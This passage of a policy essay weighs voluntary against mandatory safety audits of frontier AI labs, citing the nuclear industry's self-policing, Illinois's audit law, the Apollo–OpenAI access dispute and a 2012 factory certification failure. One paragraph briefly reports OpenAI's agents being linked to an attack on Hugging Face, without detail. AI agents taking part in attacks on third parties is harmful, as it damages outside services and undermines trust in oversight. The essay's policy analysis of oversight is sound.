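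American nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. It keeps its ratings confidential but has a good reputation for raising standards. The operators had a strong reason to police each other because another accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry.

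But the institute had a federal regulator behind it that could fine a plant or shut it down, and the industry's insurer took the institute's ratings into account. The planned AI authority would have no such regulator, so if it found that one of its three founders was running an unsafe training programme, it would have to rely on that founder to stop voluntarily.

### Voluntary or mandatory audits

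OpenAI argues that outside assessors hosted by the labs are a better check than public oversight. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), the company believes the American government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, so the industry can keep itself safe by inviting in organisations like Apollo. The argument has some merit. Voluntary arrangements produced METR's investigation and its reviews of Anthropic, and assessors are working at OpenAI more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit. If lawmakers had written specific tests into a statute, those tests would probably be out of date already.

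OpenAI has supported some legal requirements, including both California bills, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules. This support is compatible with its objections to other requirements if the law requires an audit and a private organisation carries it out. Illinois has chosen this arrangement, but it also weakens OpenAI's objection about expertise, because state officials will not have to test frontier models themselves. They will need to know enough to recognise a bad audit, which is hard but much easier than testing a model.

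Koch and his co-authors want more than self-policing, because a company in a voluntary scheme "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". One of their examples, that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, is unfair because, by OpenAI's account, it did not connect its agents with the attack until four days after the announcement. Their example of the German website is much stronger, since OpenAI knew about that incident and kept quiet.

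Amodei's plan to slow AI development is another reason to make audits mandatory. Krywko reported that Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly to confirm that any slowdown was real. A lab will slow down more readily if it trusts that its rivals are doing the same. Voluntary audits provide little of that trust, because a rival could end its auditors' access before speeding up. The auditors' departure would be a warning, but it might come too late to be useful.

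Requiring audits by law would not by itself make auditors independent. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, so a lab there could still look for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

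The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's bills because a separate state system could conflict with national and international standards that were still developing. Such conflicts are a more serious problem for AI than for most industries because AI has so few auditors. If Illinois, California and the EU each require a different report, those auditors could spend their time on paperwork instead of examining models. A single federal standard would solve that, but states might have to wait years for one.

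Some critics worry more that voluntary audits give labs credibility they haven't earned than about what the audits miss. This has happened in other industries. In August 2012, a private inspection firm certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under a voluntary standard for working conditions. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. The certificate was worse than no audit because it reassured buyers who might otherwise have asked questions.

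OpenAI's dispute with Apollo shows how a lab can claim credit early. When Axios asked about Apollo's complaint that its access was too narrow, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Mark Chen, its head of research, called the complaint a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give, and was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence ongoing talks. He may be right that Apollo spoke out partly to get better terms, since an auditor that the lab can dismiss has few other ways to apply pressure.

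Apollo's openness also makes it unlikely that anyone will mistake the pilot for a finding that the models are safe. That mistake is more likely when auditors have no right to describe the limits on their work. A company could hire such an auditor by 31 December, satisfy the White House, and tell the public only that an independent auditor is examining its models.
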